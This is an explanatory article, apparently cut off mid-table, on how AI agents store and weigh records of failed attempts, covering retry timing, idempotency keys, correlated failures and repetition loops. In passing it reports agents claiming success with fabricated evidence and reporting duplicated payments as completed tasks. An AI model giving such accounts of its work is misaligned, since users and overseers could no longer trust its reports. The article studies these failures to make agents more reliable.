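# How agents should treat records of their own failed attempts

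## What is a failure record, and how can an agent go wrong with it?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. In most current agents, a large language model makes the choices and uses tools to run commands on a computer, edit files or search the web. Many of these actions fail. Commands contain mistakes, servers don't respond, and a fix that looked right doesn't make the test pass. A *failure record* is anything the agent stores about such a failure, from the complete log of the attempt to a single line in a notes file, and it partly determines what the agent does next.

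Failure records help an agent avoid repeating mistakes, but they can also mislead it, because a record can be wrong from the start or go out of date. So the agent has to decide when to trust a record, when to doubt it and when to discard it. Versions of this problem are older than language models. Logicians have long studied how to withdraw a belief once the reason for it has gone, and engineers who build caches (stores of copied data that avoid the need to fetch the original) have to decide when a copy is too old to use.

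### The agent loop, and where an agent keeps its past

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt with the instructions and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. If the reply is a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

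Engineers call the software around the model the *harness*. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) includes in it the tool interface, the control loop, the memory store, the component that assembles each prompt and the checks on what the agent may do. A harness can be very small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a working coding agent whose main loop is 18 lines of Python. After each step, that loop stores the tool the model called, the arguments it gave and the output. In order, such entries form the *transcript*, the word-for-word log of what the agent did and what happened.

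The model retains nothing between calls, as Valente stresses, so the harness has to resend the relevant history every time. The model's only record of its past is the text the harness sends. That text can come from three places.

The *context window* is the largest amount of text the model can take in for one call. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The whole transcript of a short session fits, but command output fills the window quickly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that tool results frequently take 70–80% of the available tokens.

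When the context window is nearly full, the harness shortens the history, usually by asking the model to summarise it, and the summary replaces the transcript in the prompt. This is called *compaction*. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that the harness often still stores the full transcript, but the model no longer sees it. They estimate that summarising 800,000 tokens of the original history afresh with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for a single query. Deployed agents therefore build each new summary on the previous one, so detail that one summary drops does not come back in the next.

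How much a summary loses depends on what someone later asks. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service, told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list, and then asked those questions. The answers were close to random guessing. Whether an agent has already tried a command is the same kind of question. An ordinary session contains far fewer than 15,000 attempts, so the result probably overstates the problem for most agents, but it shows that a summary can lose this kind of fact even when the summariser has been told what the questions will be.

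A gentler method is to delete only old tool calls and their results. Anthropic recommends this as one of the safest forms of compaction, reasoning that an agent seldom needs to see the raw result of an old call again. That seems right for a directory listing, but it is less obvious for a failed attempt, because the deletion removes the error message and can leave behind the model's own comment on it.

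The last place is a *memory file*, which outlasts the session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each session begins with a fresh context window, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25KB (whichever comes first) of a notes file that Claude wrote in earlier sessions. The notes include build commands and debugging insights. The model receives them as context, and the harness does not enforce them. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex has a similar optional feature, whose files carry "known pitfalls" and some of the supporting evidence from earlier conversations into later ones. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a tool that cleans up memory files, warns that a store used over many sessions accumulates "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries".

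A failure can appear in all three places, first as an error message in the transcript, then shortened to a clause in a summary, and finally as one line in a notes file. A later session may load only that line.

### The six parts of a failure record

Suppose a coding agent needs a plotting library to add a chart to a project. It runs the install command, and at 10:02 the installer reports that its request to the package server timed out. The agent writes "no network access here, do not install packages" in its memory file. Then it draws the chart in a clumsier way and finishes the task.

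A complete record of this episode would have six parts.

| Part | In the example | What it adds to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The install command and its arguments | Nothing; the harness has the exact text |
| Conditions | 10:02, this machine, these sandbox settings | A choice of which circumstances to write down |
| Observation | "Request timed out" | Trust in the installer's account of what happened on the network |
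| Verdict | Failed | A judgement that the attempt did not reach its goal |
| Diagnosis | No network access | One cause, picked from several that fit |
| Avoidance rule | Do not install packages | A forecast that the cause will last and will affect every package |

The entries move further from what the agent observed as you go down the table, slowly at first and then quickly. The action is a recorded fact. The conditions are facts too, but nobody can list all of them, and the agent may have had no way to see the one that mattered, such as the load on the package server. The observation is the installer's message, so even here the agent relies on a program's report about the network. That message supports only the conclusion that one request to one server got no reply within the installer's time limit.

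The *verdict* can be failed, succeeded or unknown, and it is sometimes hard to determine. After a timeout it should often be unknown, because the absence of a reply does not prove that the request had no effect. If the agent was installing a package, it can check in a second by listing what is installed. But if the request was to pay an invoice, an agent that writes "failed" and tries again may pay twice.

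The *diagnosis*, the part of the record that gives the cause, goes well beyond the agent's evidence. A timeout could come from an overloaded package server, a brief network outage, a missing proxy setting, a time limit too short for a large download, or a sandbox (a restricted environment in which the harness runs commands) that blocks outgoing traffic. The first two are *temporary faults*, which clear without the agent doing anything. A missing proxy setting or a blocked sandbox is a *lasting barrier*, which stays until someone changes the environment. The agent chose a lasting barrier, although the message gave no reason to prefer that explanation.

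The *avoidance rule* then extends the diagnosis indefinitely and to every package from every source. Even a correct diagnosis might not support a rule that broad. Bolin notes, for example, that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in command-line tool, and that tools from other providers run outside it. An agent whose network access was blocked on the command line would have learned little about whether those other tools could connect.

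The agent wrote down the diagnosis and the rule but left out the command, the time and the error message, which a later reader would need to question the note. The link from a stored belief back to the observation behind it is called its *provenance*, and this note has none. A more careful entry would have read: "10:02, install of the plotting library timed out once; cause unknown; did not retry." This entry is hardly longer, and it lets the agent draw its own conclusion in the next session.

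*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same sequence and treats it as a general weakness of agent memory. An agent gets repeated timeouts from an online service, stores "API X failed", and later turns this into "avoid API X". The first note already omits the possibility that the service was only limiting the rate of requests. In the paper's terms, whether the service is down for good or busy for a minute is hidden state, which the agent never observes directly. The timeouts are partial evidence about that state, but most memory designs store one conclusion as though the agent had observed it.

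Some designs store the parts separately. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory that keeps facts about the world, the agent's own experiences and its subjective beliefs in different stores. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to a true failure record. After a research agent's attempt fails, a second agent reviews the code and output it left and fills in a form with these fields: the route attempted, the observation, the type of failure, the rationale and a recommended alternative. It has to pick some entries from fixed lists. The failure may be local, bound to a certain regime, or general; the evidence may be "inconclusive"; the recommended action ranges from a retry to abandoning the route. The second agent therefore has to answer questions that a note like "no network access here" leaves open. The form has no field for the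 time of the attempt, which is reasonable for Wang's main subject, numerical methods for equations, because a method's stability doesn't depend on when it is run, but for package installs and web services the time may be the most useful entry.

### Two opposite errors

An agent can go wrong with a failure record by giving it too little weight or too much.

An agent that gives the record too little weight may repeat what failed. If the sandbox really does block the network, each new install command will time out the same way. A run of such steps is a *repetition loop*. Agents can repeat a failure even when they have a record of it. On the visual puzzles in *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), 79% of retries ended in the same dead end as the earlier attempt, even though most of them began with a different move.

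Giving a failure record too much weight leads to *over-avoidance*, in which the agent refuses to try something that would now work because it once failed. If the package server was only busy at 10:02, every later session that follows the note will do without packages it could have had. This error is harder to notice than a loop. A looping agent fills the transcript with error messages, which are at least fresh evidence, but avoiding an action produces no evidence about it, so the agent misses the observations that could have corrected the note, as Liao and colleagues point out.

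A rule that looks only at whether an attempt failed will sometimes be wrong, because the same error can have different causes. A timeout may occur because the server is overloaded and will recover in five minutes, or because the sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic. "Always retry" works in the first case but leaves the agent in a loop in the second. "Never retry" prevents that loop, but it also makes the agent give up a working tool when the server is only overloaded. A compromise such as "three tries, then never again" limits the looping, but an agent can make all three tries within ten seconds, during the same five-minute outage, and then record a permanent ban with more confidence than after one failure. Letting the latest result overwrite the note does not help either. Liao and colleagues point out that an agent which replaces "API X failed" with "API X is operational" will change the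 note back at the next temporary error.

Prompts that warn an agent against repeating work can push it towards relying on outdated results. Valente's system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every call, tells it to use the result of an earlier read or search instead of repeating it, unless it still lacks information. This saves tokens, but if a user has since edited the file, the earlier result is out of date.

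A better policy depends on how likely it is that the barrier was real and how likely it is to still be there. The agent's confidence therefore matters as well as its conclusion. An agent's stated probabilities are *calibrated* if about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise at other levels. A later session will tend to read "No network access here" as certain, because no probability is attached. "Perhaps a 30% chance that the network is blocked" would give it a reason to try again, provided that the 30% is based on evidence.

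Even a well-judged probability can go out of date. A record is *stale* if it was true when written but no longer is. Gu gives the example of a note on which file in a project contains a certain function. After someone reorganises the code, the unchanged note is wrong, but the agent's search tools still retrieve it. Staleness is different from error, although a later session reads the same note in either case. For example, a session that starts at two o'clock might read "no network access here". If the server was only overloaded, the note was false when it was written. If the sandbox did block the network at 10:02 and the user lifted the block at noon, the note was true and has since gone stale.

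The agent usually cannot tell from the note alone that the note is stale, but it can ask whether anything might have changed since it was written. *WorldLines* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, includes a memory design based on that question. The design uses "stale" more broadly, as a warning, and labels a belief fresh only if the agent observed the fact directly and nothing that could have altered it has happened since. Otherwise, the belief is labeled stale or uncertain, or contradicted if there is evidence against it. By that standard, "no network access here" would not have been fresh even at 10:03, because the agent had inferred it from a timeout.

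## What does a failed attempt show?

At 10:03 the agent in the install example knows that one request timed out. To form a belief about the network from this, it has to compare the possible causes of the timeout. A second attempt can help distinguish them if the agent chooses one whose result depends on the cause.

### Seven causes and their predictions

The table gives the main causes of failure and what an agent should expect under each one.

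| Cause | Exact repeat at once | Changed attempt at once | Same action later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in execution | Fails if it copies a typo; may work if the slip was random, like a robot's missed grasp | Works once the agent corrects the slip | Same as at once |
| Wrong method | Fails | Works if the new method suits the task | Fails |
| Temporary fault | Usually fails | Usually fails, unless it avoids the faulty part | Usually works |
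| Lasting barrier | Fails | Fails, unless it goes around the barrier | Fails until someone removes the barrier |
| Impossible task | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Faulty test | Fails | Fails even if the solution is correct | Fails until someone repairs the test |
| Unknown outcome | May do the work twice | May do the work twice | May do the work twice, but a check beforehand is more reliable |

Immediately repeating the same action takes little effort, but the agent learns little from it, because the repeat would fail again under almost any explanation of the first failure. Changing the action tests whether the method was wrong, and waiting before a retry tests whether the fault was temporary. Reading the test is a better way to tell an impossible task from a faulty test than retrying, because nearly every attempt fails in both cases.

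Failures can also be divided in other ways. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates robot failures that a retry can fix (slips) from those it can't (traps). *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding agents' obstacles into persistent barriers, verification limits, temporary faults and mismatched tasks.

The error message often helps an agent decide whether to retry. In the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), "permission denied" and "not found" errors always recur, while a timeout, a network error or a locked database has a 50% chance of clearing on a retry. That distinction is a sensible first guess for real tools too, although "not found" can mean something different just after a payment has timed out.

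An agent's retry is often not an exact repeat, because the model may write a different command when the harness calls it again. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your Retry Logic Is Teaching the Agent the Wrong Lesson* describes a hypothetical agent that misunderstands a tool and gets the call right one time in four by luck. Such an agent would succeed within three tries 58% of the time. Anyone who saw only the final success might conclude that the network had been flaky, when the agent was at fault throughout. To test for a temporary fault, the harness has to resend the same command.

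### How the timing of a retry changes its meaning

Suppose that after the first timeout the agent puts a probability of 0.3 on a lasting barrier and 0.7 on a server outage. Outages last ten minutes on average, and the server is down 1% of the time. If there is a lasting barrier, any retry will fail. If there was only an outage, a retry will fail only if the server is still down, which becomes less likely as time passes:

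P(still down at t) = q + (1 − q)e^(−(a+b)t)

Here *a* is the rate at which outages start, *b* is the rate at which they end, and *q* = a/(a+b) is the share of time the server is down. An average outage of ten minutes gives *b* = 0.1 per minute, and *q* = 0.01 then makes *a* about 0.001 per minute. At t = 0 the formula gives 1, since the agent has just seen the server fail, and over time the value falls towards *q*. The formula assumes that an outage is just as likely to end in the next minute, however long it has lasted.

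Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a lasting barrier after a second failure at time t:

P(barrier) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × P(still down at t))

| Second attempt after | P(still down), if it was an outage | P(barrier), if the second attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 1 minute | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 10 minutes | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 30 minutes | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 1 day | 0.01 | 0.98 |

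So the same error message from the same command can be almost no evidence of a barrier or nearly conclusive evidence of one. Three failures within ten seconds still leave the probability of a barrier at about 0.30, because a single outage could cause all three. A success at any time would rule the barrier out, at least in this simple model.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses a 50% rule, under which each retry during a temporary fault has an even chance of working, however soon it comes. If real faults behaved this way, two failed retries would raise the probability of a lasting barrier from 0.30 to 0.63 within seconds. An agent trained in such an environment could learn to treat quick failed retries as much stronger evidence of a lasting barrier than they are.

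The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If outages last an hour on average, a second failure after 30 minutes raises the probability of a blocked network only from 0.3 to 0.41. The starting probability matters too. If the server is down 1% of the time, a probability of 0.3 after one timeout implies that the agent had put the chance of a blocked network at only 0.4% beforehand. That is probably too low for a coding agent in a sandbox. If 5% of such sandboxes block the network, a single timeout raises the probability to 0.84, and "no network access here" would have been a decent guess.

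An agent that stops trying after a failure at 10:02 never sees the result at 10:32 that could have corrected its conclusion. This causes what learning researchers call the hot stove effect.

### When the agent does not know whether it failed

Repeating an install that timed out usually does no harm, but repeating a payment that timed out can charge someone twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) warn in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that an agent risks such duplicates if it takes "no response" to mean "no effect".

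An agent can often avoid duplicating an action by checking whether it took effect before retrying. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work, and counted how often they duplicated an action. After a timeout, the request might never have run, might have run with its reply lost, or might still be on its way. When only the reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the original arrived.

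Li proves that checking alone cannot ensure that a request takes effect exactly once, unless there is a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent requests a payment from a customer and always completes it within some time T if the original request never runs. To do that, it must resend the request within T. If the original is merely slow and takes effect after T, the agent sees the same thing until then as if the request had never run. It therefore resends in this case too, and the customer pays twice.

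The timing of a check therefore matters, just as the timing of a retry does. In Li's simulations, when the original request landed after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of cases right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84% right. An unreliable check can also be worse than none. Frontier models duplicated 28–31% of ordinary repeatable actions when they could look them up afterwards, but only 13% when they couldn't, because then they mostly asked a human operator.

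The better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to a request so that the service carries it out at most once, even if it arrives several times. Li found no duplicates in 432 cases where an agent resent a delayed request with its original key.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns this into a rule for when a retry is justified. Either the original key protects the retry, or the evidence must show that the first request has ended, had no effect and can't have one later. This has to hold in every situation that fits what the agent has seen. A "not found" from an ordinary lookup fits three situations, and the table shows how many times the action takes effect in each.

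| Agent's choice after "not found" | Request never ran | Request still running | Request done but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, without retrying | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues count the retry with a different key as unjustified even when the request never ran and the outcome is good. That seems right for judging an agent's habits, since the agent would have done the same in the other two situations.

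The failure record should therefore give the verdict as "unknown" and include the key, because a later session can't safely resend the payment without it. Agents can't be relied on to notice afterwards that something went wrong. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

### Why repeated failures are not independent

An agent that succeeds at half of its tasks often fails eight times in a row on a single task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the probability of this would be 0.5^8, or about 0.4%.

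In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code the agent had left from earlier ones. The agents completed 51% of chains on a single attempt. Given eight separate attempts at each chain, they completed only 71% of chains at least once. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been over 99%. Different models also failed on the same chains. For 16% of the chains, no agent succeeded on the first attempt, and for another 16%, all ten did.

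The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent doesn't know in advance how hard its task is. Each failure makes a hard task more likely. The usual way to model this treats the agent's success rate on the task as unknown and describes beliefs about it with a *Beta distribution*, which has two parameters, α and β. Raising α shifts belief towards a high success rate, and raising β shifts it towards a low one. After *n* failures and no successes, the expected success rate is

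α / (α + β + n)

and the chance that the first *n* attempts all fail is the product of *n* fractions:

β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+n−1)/(α+β+n−1)

Setting α = β = 0.25 roughly reproduces the average result in BOBA. With these values, the agent nearly always or nearly never succeeds on most tasks. The predicted chance that eight attempts all fail is 29%, which matches the measured 71% success rate within eight attempts. The expected success rate starts at 50% and falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two, 7% after three and 3% after eight. The first failure lowers it by 33 percentage points and the eighth by less than half a point, so it would be a mistake to count all eight as equal evidence.

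*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows where the dependence comes from. In this model, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(α+β+1), which is 0.67 for the values above. Bay and Yearick measured 0.4–0.6 on mathematics problems with older Llama models. But when they held the problem fixed and compared separate sessions of a small model, the remaining correlation was close to zero. Both attempts failed because the problem was hard for that model, not because the first failure caused the second. These retries did not include the earlier attempt in the prompt, and an agent that does include it may do better or worse as a result.

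Waiting helps with an outage but doesn't make a hard task easier. An agent that treats every failure as a temporary fault will keep retrying a task it can't do, at longer and longer intervals.

Even so, an agent shouldn't treat a single failure as conclusive. *ScienceIDE* (2026) ran several agents repeatedly on difficult scientific programming tasks, and in 28% of model-task pairs, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure. A long run of failures doesn't prove that a task is impossible either. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) looked at 218 mathematics problems that a common procedure sets aside because a training run of a small model had found no correct answer. When the model later tried each problem 128 times, it solved 116 of them at least once. As a rule of thumb, *n* failures without a success are compatible with a success rate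 of up to about 3/*n*, which is 6% for fifty failures.

Sometimes an agent has completed the task, but a faulty test rejects its work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems in that coding benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, that benchmark had serious faults too. As agents improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so a growing share of the remaining failures is likely to be caused by faulty tests. If several strong models have failed the same task, the next agent should inspect the test before it tries another fix.

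### Whose failure was it?

Memory files can outlast the model that wrote them. An agent may therefore read "this refactoring cannot be done without breaking the build" in a note about an attempt by an older model, or by the same model with fewer tools.

Successive versions of a model can differ greatly in ability. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% of the chains in BOBA, and Opus 5.5 completed 67%. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 7.5% of first attempts at the robot tasks in *LEAF*, and GPT-6.1-Sol on 47.5%. A note from GPT-5.6-Sol about what robots can't do would be nearly useless to GPT-6.1-Sol.

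A change in the environment can also change the result, even when the model stays the same. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Anthropic that varied the computing resources given to an agent on a test of command-line tasks. Scores differed by six percentage points between the smallest and largest allocations. Moderate increases mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's work, but larger ones let it solve problems it had failed before.

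The argument against discounting a predecessor's failure is that it still shows something about the task. Cuadron and Gupta report that the difficulty lies in particular requests, and that a stronger model completes more of them rather than a different set. The BOBA figures allow a rough estimate of how much a failure shows. Even if Opus 5.5 completed every chain that Opus 4.8 completed, it would still complete 45% of the ones Opus 4.8 failed, because its total is much higher. If the older model's failures carried no information, the figure would be 67%. A Beta distribution fitted to Opus 5.5's own results gives it only about a 22% chance of completing a chain it has already failed once. For this pair of models, then, a failure by Opus 4.8 should count for at most about half as much as one by Opus 5.5.

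Some studies even find that a stronger model gains from a weaker one's memory. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) let two models read each other's stored rules for simulated banking requests. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 percentage points from rules written by the weaker Mistral Large. This is less relevant to failure records than it looks, because Mistral Large had received the correct sequence of actions after each failed attempt, so its rules could pass on answers that a bare "this failed" doesn't contain. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) likewise found that coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with their own.

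An agent may also misread a record. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) swapped memory stores between two small models, so that each used notes the other had written. Accuracy barely changed when the stores held facts in a fixed format, but with free-text notes it rose by about 10 percentage points in one direction of the swap and fell by about 13 in the other.

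A successor should weigh each part of the record separately, because the parts depend on the writer to different degrees. "The server refused this password" holds for any model until someone changes the password. "I could not make the test pass" is mostly about the model that tried, so a much stronger successor should give it little weight. A diagnosis falls somewhere in between, and the successor can reassess it if the original error message was kept. The harness should store the model version, available tools and resource limits with every failure so that the successor can make these judgments.

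## Why do agents repeat what has just failed?

Agents often try much the same thing right after a failure, even when the failed command and error message are still in the prompt. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a coding agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, tried to fix a bug in the Django web framework that needed a one-line change. The agent found the right file but edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors in a run of 36 actions without ever running the project's tests. Claude 4 Sonnet fixed the bug with a single edit in the same harness.

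### Repetition in coding agents

Newer models still repeat themselves, though usually less blatantly. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. The agents combined three harnesses with seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the step after which the agent never got back on course, then labelled what the agent mainly did with its remaining steps.

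| Main behaviour after that step | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

About 15% of failed runs ended mainly in repetition, but those runs were long, so they accounted for 29% of the wasted steps. The 15% includes agents that repeated a strategy with slightly different commands. It probably understates how often agents loop, because each run got only one label and the count leaves out successful runs, including any in which an agent looped and then recovered.

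Visible signs of trouble, such as error messages, appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. In successful runs the agent responded to at least one such sign 92% of the time, but in failed runs it did so before the point of no return only 37% of the time. Hindsight may explain part of that gap, since the annotators had read each run to its end.

In one of these runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory and some user accounts. Its commands used `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights, and they failed because the system could not find `sudo`. At the fourth step the agent wrote that it would create the accounts without `sudo`, but it then issued exactly the command that had failed at the third step, with `sudo` in it three times. Zhao and colleagues use the run as an example of a false premise, because the agent mistook a missing program for a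 missing permission. The run also suggests that an agent can state the right correction and still copy the old command.

An agent can fail several times in a row without being stuck in a loop. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare GPT-4 with Kimi K2 on another bug. Both agents took 32 steps and repeatedly made edits that failed, but Kimi K2 had explored the code first and eventually found a fix that passed. Across tasks that only some agents solved, the successful agents took slightly more steps on average than the unsuccessful ones (44, against 40). A harness that cuts off long runs would lose some of those successes.

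Benchmarks have begun to test for this behaviour directly. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a form of hallucination, because the action conflicts with the agent's own history. Some of its test cases freeze a run after a series of repeated actions and ask the model for the next step. In *Hell or High Water*, a 2025 benchmark cited in Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents struggled to find another plan after an external failure, even though every task could still be solved.

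### How a failure record can encourage a repeat

Gumaan tested whether agents repeat what has just failed because the model doesn't understand the error message, and found a different cause, at least in very small models.

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of its prompt. It is therefore possible to measure how likely a particular action is before the attempt, and how likely it is once the harness has recorded that it failed. Let C be the context before the attempt, *a* the failed action and *o* the error message. Gumaan defines the *corrective gain* of the failure record as

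G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o)

G is positive when the record makes a repeat less likely, as intended, and negative when it makes a repeat more likely.

Adding the record does two things at once. It places the exact wording of the failed action in the prompt, where the model can copy it, and it tells the model that the action failed. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply *n*, which acknowledges the call without reporting success or failure. This gives a copying term and a meaning term:

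copying = log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)

The neutral case cancels when you add them, so their sum is −G. If a model read the error and acted on it, the meaning term would be strongly negative and would outweigh the copying. In the smallest model, the copying term was 21.7 and the meaning term was 2.2, so G was −23.9. (These are natural logarithms, so each unit multiplies the probability by about 2.7.)

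Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on simulated office tools such as a calendar and a contact list. G was negative for all six. It was also negative for the three models that were also tested on repairing Python programs, with the interpreter's real error messages. In both settings, the record multiplied the probability of each token of the failed action by about 2.8 on average.

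If the probability is split among four actions (the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls), the failed call's share in the tool tests rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Copying accounted for 83% of the total effect. The meaning term was small, and in the tool tests it made a repeat more likely, which Gumaan thinks may be because an error message mentions the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the error messages made a repeat slightly less likely, but far too little to offset the copying.

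Individual models varied widely around these averages. After a failure, the failed call's share was 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.25 in Llama-3.2-1B. Under greedy decoding, where a model always picks its most likely next token, the models repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases. Nearly all of those cases came from the three SmolLM2 models, and two of the other three models never repeated the call word for word.

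Copying raises the probability of anything that resembles the prompt, including the correct call, which usually shares most of its text with the failed one. But the failed call gains much more. Its log-probability rose by 17.4 on average, compared with 4.3 for the correct call.

Gumaan also varied how the harness recorded the failure, using two of the models. Neither a bare error category nor a detailed message naming the right argument measurably changed the chance of a repeat. An error message that quoted the failed call made a repeat slightly more likely. When the transcript contained the same failure twice, the log-probability of another repeat rose by a further 3.3, so each repeat tends to make the next more likely.

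### Remedies in the small-model study

If the wording of the failed call causes most of the repetition, better error messages won't help much. The harness has to remove that wording from the prompt or stop the model from generating it again. Gumaan tried both. In the first method, the harness replaces the call with a short description, for example that a contact search failed because of an unrecognised argument name. This removed 76% of the effect. In the second, the harness leaves the transcript unchanged but blocks the model from generating a string that has already failed.

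Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks with up to six steps each, using greedy decoding.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full record | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keeps it and adds a "do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
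| Keeps the record and blocks the failed string | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Uses the description and the block | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

With only 24 tasks, several of these differences could be due to chance. The block clearly reduced repetition, and deletion clearly increased it, but the evidence that the description alone had an effect is weaker. The instruction had no clear effect on repetition, but the agent solved more tasks with it, and Gumaan does not claim to know why.

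None of the methods that clearly reduced repetition raised the number of tasks solved. In 18% of its actions, this model wrote prose when it should have called a tool, and no change to the transcript will fix that. Blocking a string also doesn't make the model change its plan. In one run, the blocked model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

The block also suits only some failures. The errors in Gumaan's tool environment include wrong arguments, missing files and read-only targets, but no timeouts. A timeout may be only a temporary fault, so a permanent block after one would act as an avoidance rule.

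The harness can still keep a complete failure record by storing the exact command and showing the model only a description. The harness needs the exact text anyway to recognise a repeat.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

Gumaan tested models that are tiny by current standards, and the effect was smaller in the larger ones. Within SmolLM2, the only family with more than one size in the study, G went from −23.9 at 135 million parameters to −13.9 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. But that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

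Evidence on larger models comes from experiments that measure something slightly different. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and, in each turn, a word whose number they had to add to a running total. The researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

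The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, became less accurate as the researchers added errors, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history. One explanation is that a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

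In one model family, Qwen3, models trained to reason at length before each answer stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step was not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, and the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn.

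The thinking models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers, so the finding may not apply to agents. A model adding up numbers can ignore its old answers, but an agent repairing a program usually has to look at its last attempt to find out what went wrong.

Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures from three benchmarks to see whether something similar happens in realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because the category includes overlong plans and misjudged progress, and because, as the researchers note, whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

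A closer parallel to a failed attempt is a wrong solution to the problem the model is working on. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such solutions in *Contextual Drag*, using 11 models and eight kinds of reasoning task. They gave each model a problem, sometimes with one or two incorrect draft solutions, and told it to check any draft before writing its own answer. They kept only problems that strong open-weight models solved some of the time. The table gives simple averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

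| Model | Accuracy without a draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
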